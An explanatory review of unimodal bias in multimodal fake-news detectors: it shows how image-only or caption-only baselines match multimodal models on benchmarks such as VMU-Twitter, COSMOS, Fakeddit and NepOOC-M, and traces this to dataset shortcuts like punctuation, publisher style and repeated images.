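# Unimodal bias in multimodal fake-news detectors: when the image or the caption alone predicts the label

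## How image-and-caption detectors work, and what it means for one input to be enough

Multimodal misinformation detection means automatically classifying items that combine a picture with text, such as news stories and social media posts, as misleading or honest. Researchers often call it multimodal fake-news detection, but Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023) avoid the term "fake news" in *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* because people use it so loosely. A modality is one kind of input, here the image or the caption. A multimodal detector is a classifier that takes both and outputs a label such as true or false.

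Researchers give detectors both the image and the caption because many misleading items have nothing visibly wrong with either one alone. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of some 136,000 fact checks up to November 2023, found that the most common way to mislead with an image was to change its context, often by pairing an unaltered photograph with a false claim about what it shows. Such a photograph has no traces of editing for software to detect.

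A detector has unimodal bias when it relies on one modality, the image or the caption, in a task meant to require both. Researchers began studying this bias because, on several standard datasets, models given only the image or only the caption score as well as models given both. Knowing what the detectors compute and how an image-caption pair can be false helps explain this result.

### From a pair to a label

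*VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) represents each example as a pair x = (I, C) of an image and a caption, with a label y that is 1 for misinformation and 0 otherwise. Training a detector means learning a function f that maps x to y.

*What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. An image encoder, a neural network pretrained on a large collection of pictures, turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers). A text encoder does the same for the caption. A fusion step combines the two vectors, and a classifier maps the result to a label. The simplest fusion method is concatenation, which places one vector after the other. Another approach trains a separate classifier on each modality and uses a final classifier to combine their scores.

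Later designs relate the two inputs at an earlier stage of processing. According to *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (2026), some use cross-attention, which lets the representation of each word depend on parts of the image, and others explicitly measure how well the text and image agree. Recent detectors build on large vision-language models, which are general-purpose language models that also accept images.

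### Kinds of image-caption pair

Papadopoulos and colleagues built VERITE, a test set of real image-caption pairs divided into three classes. A pair is true when the caption correctly describes the origin, content and context of the image. Their example is a photograph of a railway bridge collapsed into water, captioned as a collapse in Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020.

An out-of-context pair joins a genuine image with a truthful caption about a different event. The VERITE team made one by keeping the Murmansk caption and replacing the photograph with one of a collapsed railway bridge in Chile.

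A miscaptioned image is a genuine image whose caption misdescribes it. In June 2022 social media users shared a photograph of the Glastonbury festival grounds covered in litter, claiming it was taken after a speech there by the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. The fact-checking site Snopes, in *Does Photo Show Trash at Glastonbury After Greta Thunberg’s Speech?*, dated the picture to 2015, three years before Thunberg became a public figure, and Full Fact (2022), in *Old image of Glastonbury aftermath re-emerges on social media*, confirmed the year with the agency that owns it. Thunberg did speak at the 2022 festival, and festival crowds do leave litter, so the caption and the picture are each plausible on their own. Even together, they don't show that the caption is false without the date of the photograph.

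Papers use "out-of-context" differently. *XNote* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any authentic image with misleading text. One of its examples is a photograph that a user on X linked to the August 2023 fires in Hawaii, and which a correcting note identified as a rocket launch from 2019. Under VERITE's definitions, that is a miscaptioned image. *NepOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026), a study of Nepali and English posts, also counts captions about events that never happened. The narrow sense is better for studying unimodal bias, because only it requires the image and the caption to each be truthful on their own. The broad sense includes false captions, which a good enough text-only detector might catch without the image.

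Papadopoulos and colleagues also coined the term "asymmetric misinformation" for items they wanted to keep out of their test set, in which one modality contains the falsehood and the other adds little or nothing. Some of these items pair a false claim with a loosely related photograph. Their example is a claim about "deceased people turning up to vote", with an image that shares only the theme. Others pair a doctored photograph with a caption that repeats what it shows. The manipulated picture of Donald Trump's arrest that Akhtar and colleagues reproduce would be an example if its caption announced the arrest.

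The boundary is not sharp. Papadopoulos and colleagues concede that miscaptioned images are somewhat asymmetric too, since the falsehood enters through the text, but they keep these images because the caption still misrepresents something in the picture. Dufour and colleagues used a more practical test, in which a picture matters to a claim if removing it would make the claim incoherent, clearly weaker or short of evidence.

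Pictures that fail such a test are common on social media. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, used a vision-language model to label nearly 27,000 posts from X. "Decorative" images, which play no part in the deception, formed the second-largest category of misinformation. The labels are rough (human checkers judged about 79% of a sample correct), but the category is clearly not rare. Platforms have good reason to want these posts flagged, but the posts become a problem when they fill a test set meant to measure whether a detector compares image and text.

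### A four-cell example

A dataset could contain two photographs, one of a flood and one of a protest, and two captions, one describing each. All four combinations occur equally often, and a pair is labeled true only if the caption describes the photograph.

| Image | Caption | Label | Final full stop, in the altered version below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Flood | True | Yes |
| Protest | Protest | True | Yes |
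| Flood | Protest | False | No |
| Protest | Flood | False | No |

We can set the last column aside for now. The flood photograph appears twice, once with the label true and once with the label false. An image-only model must give the same output both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right, whatever its rule. The same holds for the protest photograph, and for each caption in a caption-only model. In probabilities, P(true | flood photograph) = P(true) = 1/2, so knowing the image alone doesn't change the odds, while the image and caption together determine the label.

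Receiving both inputs is still not sufficient. Suppose a detector gives the image a score s and the caption a score t, and outputs "true" when s + t is above some threshold b. To get the matched pairs right it needs

s(flood) + t(flood) > b and s(protest) + t(protest) > b,

so the four scores together must exceed 2b. To get the swapped pairs right it needs

s(flood) + t(protest) ≤ b and s(protest) + t(flood) ≤ b,

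so the same four scores must total at most 2b. Both cannot hold, and the best such a detector can do is three cells out of four. What it lacks is interaction: the part of a prediction that depends on the particular combination of image and caption and that no sum of separate scores can reproduce.

Some working detectors have exactly this additive form. Sharma and Patil trained several kinds of classifier on top of encoders that they left unchanged. One was logistic regression, which multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Applied to concatenated vectors, it yields one sum for the image and another for the caption. On their main metric, averaged over three benchmarks, logistic regression tied with XGBoost, which uses decision trees and can represent interactions. The tie is weak evidence that representing interactions helps very little on those benchmarks,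 because the trees may have failed to learn what a match looks like from vectors of that kind.

In *The Paradigm Shift*, a survey of the field, Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue for multimodal detectors on the grounds that no function of one modality can be adequate when the falsehood is a mismatch between text and image. The four cells support this argument, but it also requires the images and captions in the false pairs to look just like those in the true pairs.

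That premise fails in the last column of the table. Suppose that whoever assembled the swapped pairs left the final full stop off their captions, while the matched captions all have one. The false pairs are still false for the same reason as before, but a caption-only model can now get every item right by labelling captions with a full stop true and the rest false. It needs no information about floods, protests or photographs. An image-only model still gets half of the items right.

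A multimodal detector trained on the altered pairs might learn to compare image and caption, or it might learn the punctuation rule. Either way, it would score perfectly on further pairs of the same kind. The scores differ only when someone restores the missing full stops. A detector that compares image and caption still labels every pair correctly, while one that relies on punctuation labels every pair true and gets only half of them right.

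Khatiwada's dataset has a similar pattern: 97.8% of the true captions end in a full stop or a danda (the vertical stroke that closes a Nepali sentence), compared with 10.8% of the misleading ones.

### Bias in the data and bias in the model

"Unimodal bias" can describe a dataset or a trained model, and either can have it without the other. A dataset has the bias when one modality alone predicts its labels, and a model has it when its outputs depend mainly on one modality. In the altered example, the dataset has the bias, but a detector that compares image and caption does not. Conversely, the punctuation detector is still biased when it is tested on a dataset in which every image and every caption appears under both labels.

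Showing that a dataset is biased takes different evidence from showing that a detector is. The usual test for a dataset is a single-modality baseline, a model trained and tested on the image alone or the caption alone. A high score shows that the modality predicts the label, but a low score is less conclusive, since a stronger model might find a cue that this one missed. Neither score shows how a particular multimodal detector uses its two inputs. Testing that requires changing an input and checking the output, as Khatiwada did by swapping the images in the test set, which changed at most one prediction in 228.

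Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from training and how much from the benchmarks. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the same family of models on nine datasets. No single-modality baseline beat its multimodal counterpart on held-out items from each dataset, but some did on two widely used benchmarks, VMU-Twitter and COSMOS. The researchers conclude that training is part of the cause but that the content of the benchmarks matters more. They seem right that the benchmarks matter more, but their criterion is lenient, because a caption-only model can lose narrowly to the multimodal one and still predict most of the labels.

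### Shortcuts and real evidence

A caption-only model that performs well is not necessarily flawed, because the text is sometimes enough to show that a post is fake. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post with the text "Adolf Hitler comes back to life". No photograph could make that claim credible, so a detector can correctly reject it on the text alone. The paper makes the same point about images, using a picture of an impossibly fat cat. A visible forgery can also be enough to identify a post as fake from the image alone.

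The missing full stop, by contrast, is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but doesn't make the item true or false. One way to identify a shortcut is to imagine editing the feature. Adding a full stop to a false caption leaves it false, but removing the resurrection from the Hitler claim leaves a different claim, which may well be true. The edit also indicates whether the feature will still predict the label outside the dataset. False captions can be well punctuated, but a claim that a dead person has come back to life is false in any dataset.

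Sensational wording is a borderline case. It may accompany falsehood generally, not just in one dataset, so a detector that uses it could be of some practical help. It is still a shortcut under this definition, because a report's tone does not determine whether it is true.

Lin and colleagues use "modality bias" for both kinds of item, which is reasonable if the question is only whether one input is enough. They also stress that the answer varies from item to item. Human annotators reviewed 300 samples from each of two benchmarks and judged that roughly three quarters needed image and text equally, while the rest relied more on one or the other. But a single-modality score cannot distinguish good grounds for a prediction from bad ones. A caption-only detector could reach 80% accuracy by using absurd claims, punctuation or any mixture of the two, and finding out which requires inspecting the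 data.

### Reading the scores

Most studies report accuracy, the share of items that a model labels correctly. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score a model can get with no useful information. The chance level is 50% for two equally common labels and about a third for VERITE, which has three classes of nearly equal size. Uneven classes raise the chance level. The test portion of VMU-Twitter, a collection of tweets with images, contains 623 false items and 467 true ones, so a model that always outputs "false" scores 57%.

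Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring each class separately. For a given class, precision is the share of the items the model assigns to that class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's items that the model finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, and a perfect score is 100%.

The chance level of macro-F1 can be misleading. On a balanced two-class test, a model that always outputs "true" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100% for that class, so its F1 is about 67% for "true" and zero for the other class. Its macro-F1 is therefore 33.3%, although its accuracy is 50%. One of Khatiwada's image-only models scored exactly 33.33% on such a test, as a model that gives every item the same label would. Random guessing would have scored close to 50%.

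## What detectors score when given only the image or only the caption

Before 2023, researchers had hints that the image or the caption alone might be enough to detect fake news, but no like-for-like comparison. *Synthetic Misinformers* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) describes one such hint. The NewsCLIPpings team, which built a dataset of news photographs paired with the wrong captions, had trained a text-only model that roughly matched another group's multimodal detectors. But the text-only model used BERT, then among the best language models, while the multimodal detectors used an older and weaker text encoder. The similar results might only mean that a good text encoder makes up for a missing photograph.

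Later that year Papadopoulos and colleagues made the first systematic comparison, in the paper that introduced VERITE.

### The same detector with one input or two

They vary the input and keep the rest of the system as similar as possible. CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs from the web, turns each image and each caption into a vector of 768 numbers. A small Transformer then learns to predict the label from these vectors. A Transformer is a neural network built around self-attention, which lets the representation of each input item draw on the others. Here the input has at most two items, the image vector and the caption vector.

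A detector with one input has only one item, so self-attention has nothing to work on. If a single-input detector beat the two-input Transformer, the reason might be the Transformer's attention layers rather than its second input. The researchers therefore trained another two-input detector, the "concatenation version", which joins the two vectors into a single item. It can't make use of self-attention either, so it is a closer match for the single-input detectors than the "attention version", which keeps the vectors separate.

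For most training sets, they tried eight settings of the network for each choice of input. They kept the setting that did best on validation data, which is held back from training for this purpose.

### VMU-Twitter: the image alone does best

| Detector | Accuracy, settings chosen on the test set | Accuracy, corrected procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 83.7% | 81.0% |
| Caption only | 74.7% | not reported |
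| Both, concatenation version | 80.5% | 77.3% |
| Both, attention version | 79.7% | 76.7% |
| Best earlier multimodal detector (Intra+Inter) | 83.1% | not reported |

On VMU-Twitter, the image-only detector beat both versions that also had the caption. It also scored slightly higher than Intra+Inter, the best of five earlier multimodal detectors. That comparison is loose because Intra+Inter uses different encoders, and Papadopoulos and colleagues do not claim a record based on it. The caption-only detector scored well above the 57% that a model gets by always answering "false", so the captions also predict the label to some extent.

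The table has two columns of scores because of a problem in earlier work. Papers that used VMU-Twitter did not specify which data was used to choose settings. The VERITE team inspected the published code for two detectors, MVAE and SpotFake, and concluded that their settings had been chosen on the test set. This inflates the score, since the chosen settings are partly those that happen to suit those particular test items.

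The team first followed the same practice so that their numbers would be comparable with the earlier ones. They then repeated the experiment after reserving a tenth of the development data for choosing settings. All three scores they report for the corrected procedure are about three points lower, though some of the drop may come from having less training data. The image-only detector still led, by 3.7 and 4.3 points. An inflation of about three points makes it hard to draw conclusions from the earlier rankings on this dataset, where the top two systems were less than two points apart.

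The paper uses two measures to compare datasets. One is the percentage change in accuracy from the single-input detector to the detector with both inputs:

Δ% = 100 × (accuracy with both − accuracy with one) / accuracy with one

For the attention version and the image-only detector, the first column gives a relative change of (79.7 − 83.7) / 83.7 = −4.8%, which is a gap of four percentage points. A negative value means that the single-input detector scored higher.

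The other measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Unlike with the first measure, a positive d means that the single-input detectors scored higher. The averages and standard deviation come from training the same kind of detector on several datasets. VMU-Twitter has no d because its comparison uses only one training set.

The image-only detector's lead of three to four points is weak evidence that it is better, because the test set's 1,090 tweets share only 104 images. The lead amounts to 35 to 44 tweets, and with about ten tweets per image on average, that is equivalent to three or four images. If we treat the images as the independent items, a score of 83.7% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, which is as large as the gap. The study also used a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), so we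 can't tell how much the scores would change on a second run.

The image-only detector scored higher than both versions under both procedures, which is somewhat reassuring, but all four comparisons use the same 104 images. The results support the claim that the image alone scores about as well as the image and caption together on VMU-Twitter. They are much weaker evidence that adding the caption makes a detector worse.

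### COSMOS: the caption alone does best

COSMOS is a test set of 1,700 image-caption pairs, half of them true pairs from news outlets and half false ones from Snopes. Its original evaluation, which reported 88% accuracy, also gave the detector a second caption for each image. For false items, this caption usually gave away the answer, because it described the image correctly or explained why the first caption was wrong. *Synthetic Misinformers*, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, dropped the second caption, and no multimodal detector it tested scored above 58.1%.

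That study compared 18 training sets, nearly all of them made by corrupting true news pairs. Ten contained only out-of-context pairs. Detectors trained on these did slightly better with both inputs than with one, but none scored above 55.4% on COSMOS. The other eight included captions in which the researchers had replaced names, such as those of people and places. For four of these eight sets, the caption-only detector scored highest. With R-NESt, which swaps in random names from stories on the same topic, the caption-only detector scored 58.5% and the multimodal one 55.7%. The highest score in the study, 59.1%, also came from a caption-only detector.

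These gaps are small, and all the scores are close to chance (50%). In the VERITE paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues found a larger gap after adding training sets with false captions written by people. One of these, CHASMA-D, pairs news photographs with misleading captions from Reddit. A caption-only detector trained on it scored 72.6% on COSMOS, compared with 66.9% for the concatenation version and 61.8% for the attention version. Training on Fakeddit, a collection of more than 680,000 Reddit posts with images and roughly assigned labels, gave the same ordering, with 61.7% for the caption alone, 57.9% for concatenation and 52.5% for attention.

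A caption-only detector trained on NewsCLIPpings scored 50.0% on COSMOS, while one trained on CHASMA-D classified almost three quarters of the same captions correctly. NewsCLIPpings contains no false captions, so the detector trained on it could not learn what they look like. A low caption-only score is therefore weak evidence that the captions in a test set don't predict the label.

Averaged over all the training sets, multimodal accuracy on COSMOS was lower than caption-only accuracy by 3.5% for the attention version (d = 0.41) and 2.3% for the concatenation version (d = 0.25). The difference varied widely by training set. For the attention version, multimodal accuracy was 14.9% lower after training on CHASMA-D but about 2.5% higher after training on MEIR, an older dataset of swapped names.

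Some training sets appear in both papers, with the same encoder and very similar detectors, which gives a rough idea of how stable the results are. With R-NESt, the caption-only detector led the attention version by 2.8 points in the first paper and 4.3 in the second. With CLIP-NESt, which takes the replacement names from a similar story, the multimodal detector was 0.2 points ahead in the first paper and 2.0 points behind in the second. A two-point gap on COSMOS can evidently appear in one experiment and not in a similar one, but the CHASMA-D gaps of 5.7 and 10.8 points are harder to dismiss.

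### Test items made the same way as the training items

The VERITE paper also tests each detector on held-out items from its own training dataset. The table below gives the accuracy for six of the nine datasets. The last column lists the concatenation version first.

| Dataset | Source of the false pairs | Caption only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSt | Random mismatch within a topic | 50.0% | 50.0% | 96.5%, 96.6% |
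| NewsCLIPpings, text-text | Photograph from a story with a similar caption | 50.0% | 53.7% | 84.0%, 84.3% |
| R-NESt | Random names swapped into the caption | 82.6% | 52.1% | 91.0%, 91.2% |
| CLIP-NESt | Names swapped in from a similar story | 65.5% | 54.0% | 70.4%, 70.3% |
| CHASMA-D | News photograph with a misleading Reddit caption | 86.9% | 60.4% | 94.1%, 94.3% |
| Fakeddit | Reddit posts | 90.9% | 90.1% | 95.1%, 94.5% |

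The multimodal detectors win in every row, and the attention version beats the caption-only detector by an average of 25% across all nine datasets.

But the rows differ widely. RSt and NewsCLIPpings closely resemble the balanced four-cell example, where one input alone improves little or not at all on guessing and both together improve on it a lot. On Fakeddit, the caption-only detector scores 41 points above a chance level of 50%, and the best multimodal detector scores 45 points above it, so the caption alone achieves about nine tenths of the improvement over guessing. (The share is almost the same if the chance level is 61%, the proportion of misleading posts in Fakeddit.) The percentage change of +4.6% for Fakeddit therefore does not show that the dataset is free of unimodal bias.

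Taking the swapped names from a similar story, rather than at random, makes the false captions more plausible and the task harder, but it hardly makes the photograph more important. Caption-only accuracy drops from 82.6% to 65.5%, and multimodal accuracy drops from 91% to 70%. By the same calculation, the caption-only detector achieves about 79% of the multimodal detector's improvement over guessing when the names are random, and about 76% when they come from a similar story.

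Fakeddit's scores are also hard to reconcile with human judgment. Lin and colleagues' annotators thought that only 10% of 300 Fakeddit posts depended mainly on the text. Someone who got all of those right from the caption and guessed on the rest would score about 55%, but the caption-only detector scored 90.9%. Perhaps either input would have been enough for many of the posts the annotators called balanced. Otherwise the detector must be using features of the captions that the annotators didn't regard as evidence.

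### Single-input scores in papers from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers report single-input scores as ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to measure how much it contributes. *KEN* (Zhu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) and *SEER* (Zhu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) report them for two detectors on two datasets. One dataset consists of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. The other has 514 images from Twitter, the same number as VMU-Twitter's training and test sets combined, and appears to be a version of that collection.

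| Dataset | Detector | Text only | Image only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | KEN | 90.5% | 77.7% | 93.5% |
| Weibo | SEER | 90.3% | 80.2% | 92.9% |
| Twitter | KEN | 83.0% | 91.2% | 93.4% |
| Twitter | SEER | 84.6% | 90.5% | 93.1% |

On Twitter, the image-only version of Zhu and colleagues' *KEN* scores higher than all ten earlier multimodal systems in their comparison, the best of which reached 90.6%. On Weibo, the text-only version beats nine of the ten. These results make it hard to accept the paper's description of single-input performance as "very poor", which it gives as a reason to study multimodal methods.

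The full system beats both single-input versions, but it also uses evidence that GPT-4 finds through web search, machine-written descriptions of the images, and an analysis of the post's emotional tone. Giving the image-only version those descriptions, which are derived entirely from the image, raises its Twitter score to 91.9%. The text, the evidence, the emotional analysis and the pairing of image and text together add the remaining 1.5 points.

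One of SEER's results on Twitter resembles the VMU-Twitter finding. When Zhu and colleagues removed the features that combine text and image but kept the separate features for each, accuracy fell to 86.1%. The version without text features scored 90.5%.

Results are similar for text alone on GossipCop, a collection of entertainment news. In scores that *KITE* (2026) compiles from earlier reports, the text-only model XLNet reached 88.4%, ahead of the multimodal systems QMFND (87.9%), MCAN (86.9%) and SpotFake+ (83.9%). More recent multimodal detectors do only slightly better than XLNet. *Modality Interactive Mixture-of-Experts for Fake News Detection* (2025) reports 89.5%, and *IMEX-FND* (2026) reports 90.8%, averaged over ten runs. These scores come from different papers, which may have divided or filtered the data differently, so the exact margins mean little.

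The chance level on GossipCop is unusually high. The accuracy, precision and recall that *KITE* lists for XLNet and for an image-only network imply that about 80% of the items have the same label, so a model that always gives that label would score about 80%. The image-only network scored almost the same, at 80.2%. This fits with the inspection of the dataset in *Modality Interactive*, which found that most of the pictures were celebrity faces.

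For newer datasets, Sharma and Patil provide something close to a single-input baseline. They trained classifiers on both inputs and removed one at test time. On MiRAGeNews, a dataset of AI-generated news, one of their classifiers scored 90.0% with both inputs and 85.0% without the text. Because the classifier had only the image to go on in the second case, 85.0% is a minimum for what the image can achieve. A model trained only on images might score higher, since it could adapt to having no text.

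### What a baseline can establish

If a caption-only detector scores as high as a multimodal one on a dataset, a detector can reach that score without comparing image and caption. The multimodal detector could still have learned to compare them without scoring higher for it, because the items it gets right that way can also be classified from the caption alone.

A weak text-only baseline can underestimate how well the text predicts the label. In the scores that *KITE* collects for GossipCop, an older kind of text-only network gets 80.6%, almost eight points less than XLNet. Anyone who used the older network as the baseline would have concluded that the text was of little use and that multimodal detectors were a large improvement. The VERITE experiments avoid this problem by using the same encoder throughout, although a better text model might still find more in the captions.

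A higher score for the multimodal detector is also ambiguous. On Fakeddit, the image and the caption each predict the label about 90% of the time. If the two single-input detectors make their mistakes on different posts, adding their scores could reach 95% without any interaction between image and caption. On the random mismatches in RSt, however, neither input alone helps predict the label, while a detector given both scores 96.6% on pairs it hasn't seen before. That detector has almost certainly learned to relate the two, though perhaps only by checking whether they concern the same sort of subject.

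On VMU-Twitter, the image-only detector scored about 84%, while the detector given both inputs scored 80%. This gap is odd evidence that a detector looks only at the image, although this result invites that conclusion more than any other. A detector with both inputs could learn the same rule as the image-only detector and ignore the caption, in which case it would also score about 84%. Unless the difference is noise, either the detector learned a worse rule for the images or the captions changed some of its answers and lowered its accuracy.

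## What gives the label away: caption style, repeated images and the way data are collected

If a caption-only or image-only detector scores high, something in that input predicts the label. To identify it, researchers count how often a feature occurs under each label, train crude models on that feature alone, and remove it to see how far the scores fall. Khatiwada used all three methods on NepOOC-M, the set of Nepali and English posts, and traced most of the caption-only score to punctuation.

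### NepOOC-M: a dataset that punctuation nearly solves

The dataset contains 545 images, each with one true caption and one false one. For 469 images, both captions come word for word from a fact-checking article. Annotators wrote the captions for the other 76. The data are split into 377 images for training, 54 for validation and 114 (228 image-caption pairs) for testing, and both captions of an image are always in the same split.

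The best text-only model, a multilingual version of BERT called mBERT, has a macro-F1 of 94.65%, averaged over five training runs. The best multimodal detector combines mBERT with ResNet-50, a standard image network, and scores 94.56%. The two disagree on fewer than one test pair per run on average, and in an earlier set of runs their scores were swapped.

Trained on only 94 of the 377 training images, with 188 captions, mBERT scored 94.47% and the multimodal detector 93.86%. That is probably too little data to learn to judge claims about Nepali elections, disasters and officials, so both models may have relied on cues other than whether the claims were true.

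The likely reason is that, as mentioned earlier, 97.8% of the true captions end in a full stop or a danda, compared with only 10.8% of the false ones. Labelling a caption true if it ends in either mark, and false otherwise, would classify about 93.5% of the dataset correctly. True captions are also longer, averaging 108 characters against 72 for false ones. Perhaps fact-checkers explain the truth in full sentences but quote the false claim as a headline or fragment.

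Khatiwada then trained simple classifiers on different caption features, with and without punctuation, and retrained the two neural models on captions without punctuation.

| Model | Macro-F1, original captions | Macro-F1, no punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Caption length | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| Words | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Punctuation and script | 92.5% | 66.0% |
| Short character sequences | 91.7% | 66.9% |
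| mBERT | 94.65% | 73.90% |
| mBERT with ResNet-50 | 94.56% | 72.58% |

The classifier that uses words without punctuation scores 66.8%. A logistic regression scores 92.5% using no words, only features such as the final punctuation mark, quotation marks, digits and the share of text in each script.

Without punctuation, the neural models lose 21 and 22 points. They still score five to seven points above the best simple classifier, so they get some information from the wording, and part of that may be real evidence. Adding the image doesn't help here either, even though the detectors could now improve by more than 25 points. This is weak evidence against using images, because 377 images are very few for learning to relate photographs to Nepali text, and 55% of the false captions describe events that never happened, which a photograph may not reveal.

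Khatiwada ran the image-swap test on the multimodal detectors trained on the original captions. Swapping the test images between pairs, or replacing them with black ones, left macro-F1 between 93.9% and 94.7% and changed at most 1 of the 228 predictions in any run, which shows that the detectors had learned to classify captions. Repeating the test on the detectors trained without punctuation would be more informative, because they could not rely on that easy cue.

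Image-only models scored between 33% and 50%, but Khatiwada points out that the design guarantees a result no better than chance, as in the four-cell example. The design does not stop captions from predicting the label, because nearly all of them appear under only one. Many of the shared images are screenshots of fact-checkers' graphics with the verdict stamped on them. The stamp would give away the label if these graphics appeared only with false captions, but sharing them across labels prevents this.

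The dataset is small, and a single error on the test set changes macro-F1 by about 0.4 points. Items about the same event may also appear in both the training and test data. Neither problem can account for the effect of punctuation, since the 95% interval for mBERT's drop runs from 16 to 26 points. The pattern also isn't limited to one website. In two tests, Khatiwada excluded one publisher's items from training, and the punctuation-and-script classifier scored 98.8% and 96.3% on them.

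### COSMOS, Fakeddit and VMU-Twitter

Papadopoulos and colleagues examined the standard datasets to find where the falsehood in each item lies. In a random sample of 200 COSMOS pairs, 41% combined a false claim with associative imagery, meaning a picture that shares only the claim's theme. Another 7% had a caption that reinforced a misleading image, and 52% were miscaptioned images. These shares add up to 100% without any true pairs, so they must describe the false half of the benchmark.

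A caption-only detector did best on COSMOS, partly because a picture that adds nothing can't help a detector. A small classifier on top of CLIP is unlikely to have the information to check whether dead people voted in an election. It more likely identified false captions by learning how news captions differ in style from the kind of claim that Snopes debunks.

The same researchers judged about 45% of 300 sampled Fakeddit posts to be asymmetric, nearly all of them manipulated images. Only about 14% were misinformation that involved both image and text. Most of the others were memes, visual jokes and pictures of objects that look like faces. The researchers made these judgments themselves and call them a rough estimate.

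The figures seem to conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Lin and colleagues' annotators thought that roughly three quarters of the posts they reviewed, from Fakeddit and another benchmark, needed both inputs equally. A post can need both its picture and its title without being misinformation, as a visual joke can.

Fakeddit's labelling method is probably a bigger problem than its mix of posts. Each label depends on the reputation of the subreddit (a forum on Reddit) where the post appeared, as Gallegos Carvajal, Portelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *An In-Depth Survey on Multimodal Automatic Fact-Checking Datasets*. Posts from psbattle_artwork, a source of edited pictures, are almost all false, while those from mildlyinteresting are true. The titles of true posts average 54 characters, compared with 21 in the largest of the five false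 categories.

A detector could therefore predict many labels by recognizing the forum from either the picture or the title. This would explain how each input alone reached about 90% accuracy even though annotators thought few posts depended mainly on the text.

VMU-Twitter has 410 training images for 16,440 tweets, or about 40 tweets per image. If the tweets that share a picture also share a label, a detector can fit the training data by memorizing 410 pictures, without using the captions. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that this repetition leads models to disregard the text. Another cause they give is that the collection began as a test of image verification and contains many doctored pictures, so the falsehood is often in the image itself.

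Signs of editing explain the image-only detector's test score better than memorized images do. The test images differ from the training images, so memorization doesn't directly help, but what the detector learned about signs of editing might carry over. Training on a single tweet per image could separate the two causes.

Other researchers had noticed the repetition earlier. *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (2019) rejected the Twitter data as too small for training because it had fewer than 500 distinct images. *Multimodal Emergent Fake News Detection via Meta Neural Process Networks* (2021) reports 514 images for 12,617 Twitter posts, compared with 7,606 images for 7,608 posts from Weibo.

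The subject matter of the tweets may give away some labels. *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (2022) presents word clouds in which "syrian" and "HERO" stand out among the false tweets, and "earthquake" and "hurricane" among the true ones. The development set covers only 11 rumor-related events, so the name of an event could predict the label even though it doesn't make a tweet true or false.

### Wording from fact-checking articles

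Dataset builders often take false claims from fact-checking sites, and sometimes copy the fact-checkers' words along with them. In NepOOC-M, phrases such as "misleading" or "claim is false" occur in 16% of the false captions and 30% of the true ones, presumably because many true captions come from the sentence in which a fact-checker corrects the claim. The cue is weak, since labeling captions true if they contain such a phrase and false otherwise would be right for only about 57% of the dataset. Papadopoulos and colleagues removed giveaway words by hand when they built VERITE.

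Factify2 has a much more serious leak. Each item pairs a claim with evidence, and the task is to decide how the evidence bears on the claim. Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues report that the evidence for refuted claims is a fact-checking article that explicitly calls the claim false. Participants in a workshop on the dataset identified this class with up to 100% accuracy.

The dataset would be biased even without the evidence. Refuted claims average 109 characters, compared with 187 to 193 for the other classes, and almost none of them contain a web link. A system could learn these patterns and do well without reading an article or looking at a picture.

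### True and false items from different publishers

In the widely used Weibo dataset, the false posts come from the platform's official rumor-debunking system. According to *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, the true items come from authoritative outlets such as People's Daily Online. A detector trained on this dataset might therefore label a post true because it looks like the work of a professional newsroom.

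The most detailed measurement of this effect comes from a text-only corpus. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) studies the ISOT corpus, which has 21,417 true articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 false ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the true articles and 0.04% of the false ones.

Removing the name hardly helps. After Verma deleted it along with all duplicate articles, the F1 of a logistic regression fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. The model still scored 92.6% without the 1,000 most informative words. No short list of words captures the difference between the true and false articles, because Reuters articles have their own ways of attributing statements and giving dates, while the false articles contain many references to videos and featured images.

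The large loss in NepOOC-M shows that punctuation mattered there. The agency's name may still have given the label away in ISOT, where many other features convey the same information and could have kept the loss small.

Verma also tested the models on LIAR, a collection of short political statements checked by the site PolitiFact. All of them did little better than chance at ranking false statements above true ones. The change of genre may explain part of that failure, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles more than 400. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, beat the simpler models on ordinary test articles, but its performance fell more than theirs when the test covered new topics.

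Text length can also differ between true and false items in datasets with images. In FineFake, a news dataset with 16,909 items, Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues found that false items average 488 characters and true ones 2,446. They consider length a strong predictor of the label in this dataset.

### Replaced names and words

Some researchers create false captions by replacing names in true ones. If the new name doesn't fit the rest of the sentence, a caption-only detector can spot the edit. In the VERITE experiments, such a detector scored well above chance on all three datasets with replaced names, including 72.2% on MEIR.

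By contrast, the detector scored exactly 50% on random mismatches of photographs and unedited captions. The true pairs in that dataset come from the same news collection as those in R-NESt, where the replacement names are random, so the edits must give the label away. Some of the detector's success may still be legitimate, since a caption that gives a country the wrong president is false whatever the photograph shows.

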